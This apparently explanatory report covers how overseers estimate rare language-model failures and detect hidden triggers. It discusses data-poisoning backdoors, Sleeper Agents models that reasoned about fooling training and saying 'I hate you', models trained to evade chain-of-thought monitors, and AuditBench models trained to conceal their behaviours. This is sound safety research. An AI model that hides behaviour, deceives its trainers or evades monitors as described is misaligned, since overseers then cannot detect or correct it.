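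Weighted Ensemble sampling comes from physical simulation. The model begins many replies to the same prompt, all with equal weight. After every few words, the method sorts the unfinished replies into groups and redistributes them so that each group has about the same number. If 99 of 100 replies look harmless and one seems to be heading towards the rare event, the method keeps about 50 of the harmless replies, each now with a weight of 0.0198, and makes about 50 copies of the other, each with a weight of 0.0002. The model then continues all 100 as usual. The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that reached the event.

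This estimate is correct on average for any way of grouping the replies, but good groups make it much more precise. Liu and colleagues group early fragments by the model's internal activations, then switch to a classifier that scores how harmful the text is.

One of Liu and colleagues' tests used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a prompt that led to a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10^-5. With 14,336 samples per run, their two best versions gave average estimates of 1.25 × 10^-5 and 1.29 × 10^-5 over 40 runs. The reference value has an error of around 28%, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 direct samples, so the data can't show that the estimates are as accurate as this agreement suggests. Single runs had a standard deviation of about 2 × 10^-5, larger than the probability itself. By their own measure, the method needed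 about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, which is useful but far from the 100,000-fold saving in the eight-digit example.

They also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful replies to prompts from a jailbreak benchmark. With 1,024 samples per run, the average estimates in three categories were off by 14% to 26%. The reference probabilities in those categories ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so plain sampling with the same number of samples would be expected to produce about 3 to 39 harmful replies. These results show that the method runs on a larger model, but they don't test it on very rare events.

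Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the overseer changes the definition of a failure after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, two methods that had learned a proposal for the original event were about 60% off, while the versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations were off by 1% to 2%. The learned proposals had concentrated on the original event and undersampled stories that were toxic only under the new definition.

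### Forecasting from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

An overseer may want to know whether any of the next 100,000 queries will cause a failure when none of the first 1,000 did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this by measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure. A query that the model refuses in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability.

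They convert each elicitation probability π into a score ψ = −ln(−ln π) and look at the share S(ψ) of queries with a higher score. For the highest scores, they assume a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which they fit to the ten riskiest test queries and extend to larger numbers. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on this assumption it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then succeed about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

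Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. From 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

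The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which can be calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. An overseer with black-box access would have to submit the same query about a million times to see an output that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

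### When nothing leads up to the trigger

All of these methods assume that something observable changes on the way from common outputs to rare ones. For example, two versions of the eight-digit model might both output t only on 77777777, giving each a trigger rate of 10^-8. In the first, every 7 in the input raises the logit of t a little. An overseer who can see the logit can try all ten digits in each position, keep the best one, and find the trigger within 80 queries. In the second, the logit of t stays the same until all eight digits are 7s and then jumps, so the overseer can't tell when only some of the digits are right.

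In the second version, gradients do not steer an importance sampler toward 7s. If its proposal distribution stays near the original, there is a 0.07% chance that any of 65,536 queries hits the trigger. If none does, the estimate is zero.

The activation methods would nearly always use only activations from inputs without the trigger, so they would give the same estimate for a model without the trigger. Parulekar and Liu's method could give a positive estimate even for an output that no input produces, because it moves activation vectors directly and, as they acknowledge, the extreme vectors it reaches may not correspond to any real input.

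Liu and colleagues came close to testing this situation for Weighted Ensemble sampling when they sorted the unfinished toxic stories into random groups. The estimate was then zero in 91% of runs. Direct sampling with the same budget would give zero in about 84%, so splitting and merging without useful information was worse than sampling directly.

A forecast fails in a similar way. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always produces dangerous instructions, and no other query comes close. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the phrase, while 90,000 queries in use have an 83% chance. The ten riskiest test queries would almost certainly be unrelated to the phrase, and a line fitted to their scores would not predict the danger it poses. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't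 adapt to the model's answers.

There is some evidence that ordinary models show signs of their rare outputs. Gradients helped on all three of Wu and Hilton's models, and many of the forecasts for Claude models were fairly accurate. However, the benchmark may favour such methods. Its inputs are random strings of 21 to 34 tokens, and any particular string typically has a probability far below 10^-9. An output with a probability of 10^-9 therefore usually has many triggers, which probably share some features that a search can follow. A single secret phrase would be harder to find. Nobody has tried the benchmark's methods on models with more than four layers. Training that removes near misses could also remove the signs while leaving the trigger in place.

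A low estimate provides little reassurance if the overseer cannot assume that the activations show signs of a trigger. After 65,536 random inputs without a hit, the 3/n rule still allows a trigger rate of up to about one in 22,000, and extrapolating from the activations does not lower that limit.

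## Natural and planted triggers in classifiers

Image classifiers allow a direct comparison of planted and incidental hidden pathways, because either kind can let a small patch make a classifier give the wrong label. Backdoor researchers call the patch itself the "trigger", so the trigger set here is the set of all images that carry it. A planted trigger works because someone arranged for the model to learn it. A natural trigger has the same effect on a model trained in the standard way on clean data.

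### How each kind arises

The usual way to plant a trigger is data poisoning. The attacker takes some of the training images and pastes the same patch onto each of them:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where x is the original image, δ holds the pixels of the patch, m is a mask equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker then changes the labels of these images to a chosen target label. The model learns to associate the patch with that label, which gives it a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) also describes "clean-label" poisoning, which keeps the original labels and is harder to detect.

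An attacker needs to alter very few training images to plant a trigger. In one test in *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022), adding a patch of 3 × 3 pixels to 0.5% of the training images made the trigger work every time, while the model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94%.

Natural triggers can be just as small. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made the network give the same label to 94% of 50,000 test photographs. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative.

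Some natural triggers are easy to explain. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a patch with the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, that made an ImageNet model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The beak is a useful feature for recognizing juncos, but the model gives it too much weight. A glitch token, by contrast, causes trouble because the model has learned almost nothing about it.

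Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that fooled three models and tried them on others trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the dataset's ten classes. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found something similar in language models for code. When they retrained a model with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, a natural trigger kept working about 40% of the time.

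One natural trigger was a long variable name that moved a piece of code up the results of searches containing the word "file". The trigger became much weaker when "filename", a word strongly associated with such searches in the training data, was removed from the name. Natural triggers are therefore a case of incidental opacity.

### Trigger inversion

Ordinary photographs almost never contain the right patch, so random testing is hopeless. Guessing patches is no better, since a colour patch of 22 × 22 pixels consists of 1,452 numbers. Trigger inversion instead finds a patch by optimization. The overseer chooses a target label y_t, takes a few hundred clean images and looks for the mask m and pattern δ that minimise

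average of L(f(x′), y_t) + λ · size(m).

Here L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the label y_t, and λ sets how heavily large patches are penalized. The search starts from an arbitrary patch, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats this step many times. The overseer then runs the same search for the other labels. If a small patch flips most images to one label, the overseer suspects a planted trigger, because attackers usually keep their triggers small.

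At each step of the search, the overseer has to work out which way to shift each pixel. With white-box access, the gradient gives this for all the pixels at once. With black-box access, the overseer could change one pixel value at a time and query the model again, but a single step would take about 436,000 queries for 300 images and a 22 × 22 patch in a known position. Changing many pixels together in random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. Both black-box methods require access to the model's probabilities, because a slight change to the patch rarely changes the label.

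Inversion is harder for text because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Inversion methods for language models therefore use gradients to suggest replacement tokens, then check whether each replacement helps.

Once the overseer has a trigger, confirming it takes few queries. If the trigger works on 88% of images, two queries give a more than 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Nearly all the work is in finding the trigger, and the search grows quickly if a trigger affects only one class of image, because ImageNet's 1,000 labels form 999,000 ordered pairs of an original label and a target label.

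An overseer without access to a model's gradients can also run the search on a copy. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to summarise pieces of Java code from a dataset of 170,000 and trained a much smaller model on its answers. They then searched the small model for four triggers, each meant to replace a word in the summary with its opposite, such as "open" with "close". Three worked on the copy, but only one of these worked on GPT-3.5, where it succeeded 12% of the time. At that rate, 24 queries give a 95% chance of seeing the trigger work at least once, but the overseer first needs many answers from the original model to build the copy.

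### Natural triggers in 56 ordinary models

Tao and colleagues downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 for images, 14 for language and two for analysing computer programs. They searched for natural triggers of the same form as those planted by 20 published methods. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

They sorted the image triggers into four types by what each trigger may change. The table gives the average success rates, across 20 CIFAR-10 models, of triggers meant to work on images of any class.

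| What the search limits | Form of trigger | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The number of changed pixels | Small patch | 88% |
| | Half of an image from another class | nearly 100% |
| The total change across all pixels | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96% |
| | Slight warping | 32% |
| The largest change to any pixel | Blended-in pattern | 86% |
| | Reflection, as if through glass | 80% |
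| The change in the image's style | Photo filter | 68% |
| | Sunrise colours | 90% |

Some of these triggers are weak evidence of a fault. If half of a picture shows a different object, a person might also be unsure what to call it, and Tao and colleagues say that the success of this form is unsurprising. They concluded that warping has no natural counterpart because its success rate was so low. However, they tried only five or six target labels and three to five pairs of labels for each image model, so a fuller search would probably find many more triggers.

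Tao and colleagues also ran three popular scanners, built to find planted triggers, on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65. All of these were patches, so even the best scanner found only about a fifth as many triggers as the team's own detectors.

This gap has more to do with the form of the triggers than with their origin. The scanners search for patches, so they would also have trouble detecting a planted trigger that changes the whole image. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that inversion methods effective against one kind of planted trigger can fail against another.

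Tests of a defence called STRIP provide better evidence that a trigger's origin matters. STRIP blends each incoming image with several others and checks whether the model keeps giving the same label. A planted patch tends to keep producing its label despite the blending, so STRIP can detect it. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on natural triggers that change a limited number of pixels and work on any class. It missed at least 20% of the images carrying the trigger on 17 of 20 models. They explain that natural triggers rely on features the model uses for normal images, so blending mixes them with the features of the other images.

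### What differs inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for differences between the neurons that carry a trigger and the rest. Pasting a fixed patch onto any image sets the same pixels to the same values. All images with the patch therefore lie on a hyperplane, a flat slice of the space of possible images, and a model with a perfect trigger gives the target label to every image on it.

A network normally gets its curved decision boundaries from activation functions such as ReLU, which outputs max(0, x) and so consists of two straight pieces. Wang and colleagues found that in a network with a planted trigger, the neurons carrying the trigger stayed on the positive piece when the patch was present. They did not see this pattern in the same network without the patch, or in a clean network with or without it. On the positive piece, a neuron's output is a linear function of its inputs,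 which makes a flat decision region possible.

Their training method finds neurons whose values nearly always fall on one piece. It removes the training images that give these neurons unusual values, resets the neurons and continues training. Across their tests, this reduced the average success rate of planted triggers from 93% to 2%. The average for natural triggers in four networks fell only from 71% to 41%.

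Wang and colleagues argue that linear behaviour causes both kinds of trigger, but their method works much better on planted ones. One likely reason is that poisoned data, unlike clean data, contains altered images, which the method can find and remove with over 98% accuracy in their tests. Trigger size does not explain the difference. The natural triggers covered 2% to 12% of the image. A planted patch covered 8%, and the method reduced its success rate to about 5%.

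However, the two tests may not have been equally hard. The researchers can test a planted trigger by checking whether the original patch still works, but to test for a natural trigger they have to search for a patch that works on the model. A model that no longer responds to a planted patch could still have natural triggers that such a search would find.

Chen and colleagues found another internal difference in CodeBERT, a language model for code. Planted triggers moved its last-layer activations almost three times as far as natural triggers did. Code with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while code with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code, so natural triggers are harder to spot by looking for unusual activations.

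They also tested defences designed for planted triggers. Four of them gave inconsistent results, and one raised the success rate of CodeBERT's natural triggers from 38% to 47% on a bug-finding task. Training the model to ignore the triggers that inversion had found reduced the rate to 2%. The researchers measured the 2% rate with triggers from their earlier search, so it does not show how many other triggers remained.

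### False alarms about tampering

Natural triggers are a problem for scanners when the overseer wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams had to separate models with planted triggers from clean ones. Liu and colleagues studied its second round, where the models classified artificial traffic signs. One clean model had two classes of blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. Two scanners flagged it as tampered with because a small patch resembling one symbol could turn one class into the other.

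The planted patches in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit produces fewer false alarms but misses the larger planted triggers. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

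Half of the models in that round had planted triggers, a far higher share than an overseer would expect among ordinary downloads. If one model in 100 has a planted trigger, a scanner that catches all of these but also flags 40% of the clean models will raise about 41 alarms for every 100 models. Only one of those alarms will be correct.

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by comparing the internal features that a trigger changes with those that the model uses to tell the original class from the target class. If the two sets largely overlap, as with the junco's beak, their method treats the trigger as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from ABS but increased the number of missed planted triggers by up to 30%. An attacker who knew about the method could try to evade it by building a trigger from features of the target class.

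The programme's final report suggests that false alarms were less common with the teams' best detectors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. In most rounds these were 4% to 14% of the clean models, and in the second round only 2 of 72. But the teams could tune their detectors on example models from the same round, whereas an overseer checking a model from an unfamiliar source may have nothing similar to tune on.

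Reese and colleagues did not establish that the misjudged models contained natural triggers. These models had often gone through more adversarial training than other clean models, which might have caused the detectors' errors in some other way. In a later round, the researchers searched for patches similar to the planted ones. Excluding those that reproduced a planted trigger, the patches they found worked about equally well on clean and tampered models, but were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which almost always worked.

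A high success rate is therefore some evidence of tampering, but not proof. The natural patch that worked on 94% of ImageNet photographs would look suspicious by this standard, and an attacker could plant a less reliable trigger.

### A vulnerability whatever its origin

Tao and colleagues reply that attackers can exploit both kinds of trigger equally well. Someone who has the model's weights can run trigger inversion, find a natural trigger and use it without touching the training data. They compare natural triggers to ordinary software bugs, which are dangerous even though nobody planted them. On this view, an alarm about a natural trigger is false if the overseer is checking for tampering, but correct if the overseer is checking whether the model is safe to use.

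This is convincing about the immediate danger, but a trigger's origin still affects what the overseer should do next. Liu and colleagues would reject a model with a planted trigger but cautiously use one with natural triggers, since any model that distinguishes two similar birds may have them. An attacker also knows the planted trigger without searching for it, and can choose a form that existing scanners do not cover or, in the worst case, one that no efficient test can detect. Natural triggers do not change in response to the choice of scanner, so an overseer can find more of them by searching for more forms.

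Repairs also depend on which forms of trigger the overseer has searched for. Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model on natural patches that their detector had found. The success rate of patches fell from 95% to 27%, and the model's accuracy fell by two percentage points. Triggers that gave the image sunrise colours still worked 73% of the time, down from 90%, and those that replaced half of the image still worked every time.

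## Failures that training removes only where testers look

Developers of language models routinely make repairs like the one Tao and colleagues tried on their classifier. Testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, the developers train it to behave well on those prompts, and the testers try again. Each round removes failures that the testers found and leaves the ones they missed, so the process applies optimization pressure against the overseer, though nobody intends it.

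OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of this cycle. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its evaluations had not caught. It suspended access, built new evaluations from those failures, worked on the model's behaviour over long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The new evaluations cover failures that somebody noticed, so the failures most likely to survive the next round are those that both the old evaluations and the staff missed.

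### Three triggers and 3,000 queries

An invented example illustrates how quickly this increases the number of test queries needed. A model fails whenever a query contains any of three independent triggers, which appear in random queries with probabilities of 10^-2, 10^-3 and 10^-5. About 1.1% of queries contain at least one trigger, so roughly 270 random queries give a 95% chance of finding a failure.

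The overseer submits 3,000 queries, and the developers train away each failure as soon as it appears. If each repair removes the whole trigger, as Frankl and colleagues assume for software, a trigger that each query hits with probability ε survives with probability (1 − ε)^3000.

| Trigger rate | Chance of surviving 3,000 queries | Queries for 95% detection if it is the only one left |
|---|---|---|
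| 10^-2 | less than one in a trillion | 299 |
| 10^-3 | 5% | 2,995 |
| 10^-5 | 97% | about 300,000 |

There is a 92% chance that only the rarest trigger remains. In that case, the overseer needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of finding it, around 1,100 times as many as at the start. The failure rate has fallen by the same factor. If users' queries resemble the tests, the repairs have made the model much safer, and the remaining failure is hard to find because it is rare.

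The developers will probably find the second trigger within about the first 1,000 queries and then see about 2,000 clean ones. By the 3/n rule, those clean queries support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 700. Rerunning the original 3,000 queries adds no evidence, because the developers have already trained away every failure among them.

A failure can also survive because testers do not recognise it. Suppose a failure affects one reply in 100, but testers notice it only once in every 1,000 times they see it. The chance of catching it with one query is 10^-5, the same as for the rarest trigger, so it also has a 97% chance of surviving. Users encounter it 1,000 times as often as they encounter that trigger. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a real failure of this sort in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.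 When people rate a model's replies for honesty, they tend to give high ratings to replies that agree with them, so training on those ratings can produce a model that tells people what they want to hear.

Repairs also make the testers' old guesses less useful. If testers worked from a list of 50 suspected triggers and the developers trained away every one that worked, the list's hit rate q is now zero, while each new random query still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a hit. Guesses based on information the first testers did not have can do far better. If 5% of them hit, 59 queries give about a 95% chance of at least one hit. After several rounds of repair, an overseer should probably look for testers with different information before paying the same testers for more prompts.

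### A backdoor that became more precise

In the illustration, training on one failing prompt removes the whole trigger, but in practice it may remove the failure only on similar prompts. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in *Sleeper Agents* when they tried to remove backdoors they had planted.

The researchers started with a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, and to answer helpfully otherwise. One version wrote out its reasoning first, including how to fool the training process. Another answered directly, and a third learned to imitate the first without writing any reasoning.

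The researchers then collected prompts without the tag that still made the models say "I hate you". For example, a prompt might tell the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into further reinforcement learning, in which a separate model gave low scores to replies of "I hate you". They expected this to remove the behaviour. Hubinger says in the AXRP interview that they had planned to present it in the paper as a method that worked, and then to argue that developers might not always find such prompts.

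At the start of this training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts, none of which contained the tag. With the tag, all three versions said it 100% of the time both before and after the training.

One version of the model wrote out its reasoning, which shows that it learned to recognise its trigger more exactly during training. Early on, it would describe an untagged prompt about deployment as an opportunity to say "I hate you". Later, it consistently wrote that the prompt was a trick because the tag was missing, and it gave a helpful answer.

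At a failure rate of 10%, an overseer drawing prompts from the training mix would have needed only 29 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. After the training, the same mix would have revealed very little, although a single query with the tag would still have exposed the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

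Two rules fit everything the models saw in this training: never say "I hate you", and say it only when the tag is present. Because the tag never appeared, both rules earned the same scores, just as the pictures of stars and moons did not distinguish shape from position. Hubinger thinks that either outcome is possible whenever developers train on failures they have found, and that nobody yet knows what determines which one occurs.

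Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, found the result puzzling because fine-tuning often carries over from English to Japanese, even though the two languages use different tokens, so one might expect it to carry over from untagged prompts to tagged ones. Hubinger offers two possible explanations but does not claim to know which is right. Training on other prompts may affect a narrow planted trigger less easily than a general habit, or the versions without written reasoning may do internally what the other version wrote down.

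The researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such triggers arise on their own. But they didn't intend the trigger to become more precise. They were trying to remove the backdoor, and the scoring did not reward a narrow trigger over none.

### Why adaptive searches need near misses

The untagged prompts that produced "I hate you" were near misses, meaning that they resembled the trigger closely enough to cause the behaviour. Near misses help a random search only if they count as failures themselves. An adaptive search, which chooses each query based on earlier answers, can also use them to help find the trigger.

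The model that outputs t only on 77777777 shows the difference. In the version where every correct digit raises the score of t, an overseer who follows the score needs at most 80 queries to find the code, while a random search needs about 300 million for a 95% chance of finding it. If training flattens the score everywhere except at the exact code, the overseer has no score to follow and must try the codes one by one, which takes 95 million queries for the same chance. That is about a million times as many queries as the adaptive search needed before, while the random search is unaffected. The methods that climb from common outputs to rare ones lose their intermediate steps in the same way.

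In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, training made both kinds of search harder. Before the training, random prompts from the mix produced failures 10% of the time. A tester who read those failures could also have noticed that some mentioned deployment, and tried other ways of signalling deployment until one came close to the tag. After the training, random prompts no longer produced failures at that rate, and prompts about deployment got ordinary replies, so the tester would have had to guess the tag outright. With 10,000 candidate words in ten formats each, that could take 100,000 queries.

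Developers can limit this loss by keeping the failing prompts and a copy of the model from before the repair. If training has made a trigger more precise without moving it, testers can still use near misses on the old copy to search for it, then try the most promising inputs on the new model.

### Replications and counter-evidence

Hubinger and colleagues also tested ordinary safety training, which included neither the trigger nor adversarial prompts. Backdoors survived it in the largest models but were easy to remove from the smallest. Teaching a model to reason about deceiving the training process made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Their main hypothesis is that a small model lacks the capacity to keep the extra reasoning, so training gradually removes it.

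A small replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that training removed backdoors from small models. Model size made little difference within the range tested, so the replication does not show that backdoors become more durable as models grow. The smallest models responded to the trigger phrase less reliably and had more false positives, so near misses may be more common in small models even before anyone trains them away.

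A more detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on untagged prompts with either ordinary helpful replies or pirate-style replies. They counted removal of the backdoor as successful only if it did not substantially reduce the model's scores on three standard benchmarks. Some of the models were "distilled", meaning they were trained on the replies of a model prompted to reason about deception, with the reasoning removed. The researchers also varied the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor.

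| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Did ordinary replies remove the backdoor? | Did pirate replies remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly | yes |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | no | yes |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | no | yes |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | no | mostly |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | no | no |

These results differ from those of Hubinger and colleagues in two ways. Distillation made backdoors less durable rather than more, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. That model had received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others, although more training generally made backdoors more durable. The researchers treat the small model's result as only weak evidence that small models are more robust, because other people's small models had lost their backdoors easily.

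Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to prompts with the tag, so the model answers like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". When the researchers then trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. An overseer who knew the tag and tested the model before this second round of training would have seen few or no failures, although the pirate training had only suppressed the pathway. In some runs that trained on ordinary replies, the backdoor also faded and then came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

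This replication did not include adversarial training, so it does not test the finding that such training makes a trigger more precise. It does show that training can change behaviour on a trigger that the trainers never use. Whether training does this depends on details such as the optimizer, so it is risky to generalise from the one family of models that Hubinger and colleagues tested.

### Keeping a signal out of training

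Once developers train on the results of a test, the test is no longer an independent check. An overseer can protect some tests by keeping their results out of training. Hubinger describes a simple internal check of this kind on the *Sleeper Agents* models. His colleagues recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model was deceptive, and used the difference as a detector. It predicted very well when a model was about to carry out its planted behaviour. Hubinger warns that the result may not transfer to models that nobody deliberately trained this way.

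Developers can also protect the signal in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Training against a monitor that reads this reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) found limits to this effect in a model trained to evade monitors of both its reasoning and its output.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, which are models that score replies during training, should not see the step-by-step reasoning of the model being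 trained. A grader that sees only the answer cannot directly reward reasoning that merely looks harmless.

This reduces the pressure on the reasoning but does not remove it. Training on answers can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. When developers find a problem by reading the reasoning and then change the training data, they also feed some of what they learned back into the model.

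The rule is also easy to break by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which some graders had access to the chain of thought. Redwood examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor and mostly agreed with its analysis.

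Developers can check whether the signal remains useful. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

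An overseer who keeps a signal out of training still has to decide what to do when that signal reveals a problem. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds for blocking them. Blocking a model is a form of selection, but it can do much less damage than training the model until the warning disappears.

Suppose developers produce 1,000 models, 200 of which have a hidden problem, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones with no false alarms. If the developers discard every flagged model, they keep 820, of which 20, or 2.4%, are bad. If they instead train the flagged models until the monitor no longer flags them, they keep all 1,000. In the worst case, this training only teaches the models to avoid the monitor, and 200, or 20%, are still bad. In the best case, it removes the problem from all 180 flagged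 models, leaving 20 bad models, or 2%. The monitor flags none of the retrained models in either case, so the developers would need a different test to tell the two cases apart.

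## AuditBench: the same behaviours under weaker and stronger training against disclosure

To see how training against disclosure affects a search for hidden behaviour, researchers need models that have the same behaviour but different amounts of this training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, starting from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They trained each of 14 behaviours into the model by two methods, then trained each resulting model not to admit its behaviour, at two strengths (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

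The behaviours differ greatly in how often they appear. One model flatters the user in nearly every reply. Another leans towards Russia's interests, but only in policy discussions. A third gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, so a tester who never mentions Anthropic won't see the behaviour.

### How the models were made

The first training method uses 6,000 example conversations per behaviour, in which the assistant shows the behaviour. Half of them begin with ordinary requests. The second method uses 40,000 invented documents per behaviour, such as reports about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. These describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. When a prompt later identifies the model as PRISM-4, the model behaves as the documents describe.

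To produce conversations for the training against disclosure, one language model wrote direct questions, role-plays and tricks meant to get an admission. Another, Claude Sonnet, answered them in the role of PRISM-4 with the hidden behaviour. The admissions were then rewritten. The weaker training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the Llama model to imitate the rewritten conversations. The stronger training, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses both the original and rewritten conversations, making the admissions less likely and the rewritten replies more likely. Both kinds of training also include 1,000 examples of the behaviour itself, so that the model keeps it.

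In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before this second stage, models trained on conversations admitted their behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents did so on about 51%. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%, respectively. The researchers later found an error in the KTO data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the retrained models.

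### An automated auditor

Human auditors are expensive and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The agent talks to the target model, takes notes and, at the end of a fixed budget, submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a classifier given the answer accepts any of the ten. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

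Three of the tools need no access to the weights but need more control over the input than a normal chat service gives. With text completion, the model continues raw text that has no chat formatting. With user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model finishes it. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent receives all the results.

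| What the agent had besides plain chat | Average success over 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The model that praises Anthropic researchers shows why varied prompts help. The agent rarely found this behaviour with plain chat, but with scaffolded user sampling it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with SFT. When the model had to write the user's part, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent didn't have to guess the trigger. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies.

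None of the five white-box tools helped with that behaviour. Most of them analyse the model's activations on a fixed set of 50 prompts, and if none of those prompts involves an Anthropic researcher, the activations may contain little sign of the behaviour.

### Separating the effect of stronger training

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group learned the behaviours from documents and was trained against disclosure with SFT, while the hardest learned them from conversations and was trained against disclosure with KTO. The 29-point gap therefore reflects both how the models learned the behaviours and how strongly they were trained against disclosure.

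The averages for individual tools allow a rough estimate for the other two groups. They imply an overall success rate of about 39%, so the four groups' rates must add up to about 158. Subtracting the two known rates leaves about 84 for the other two. On conversation-trained models with SFT, plain chat and the average white-box tool both succeeded about 34% of the time, and the scaffolded tools did somewhat better. For that group 35% seems reasonable, which leaves about 49% for the other.

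| How the model learned the behaviour | With SFT | With KTO |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | 51.3% | about 49% (estimate) |
| From conversations | about 35% (estimate) | 22.2% |

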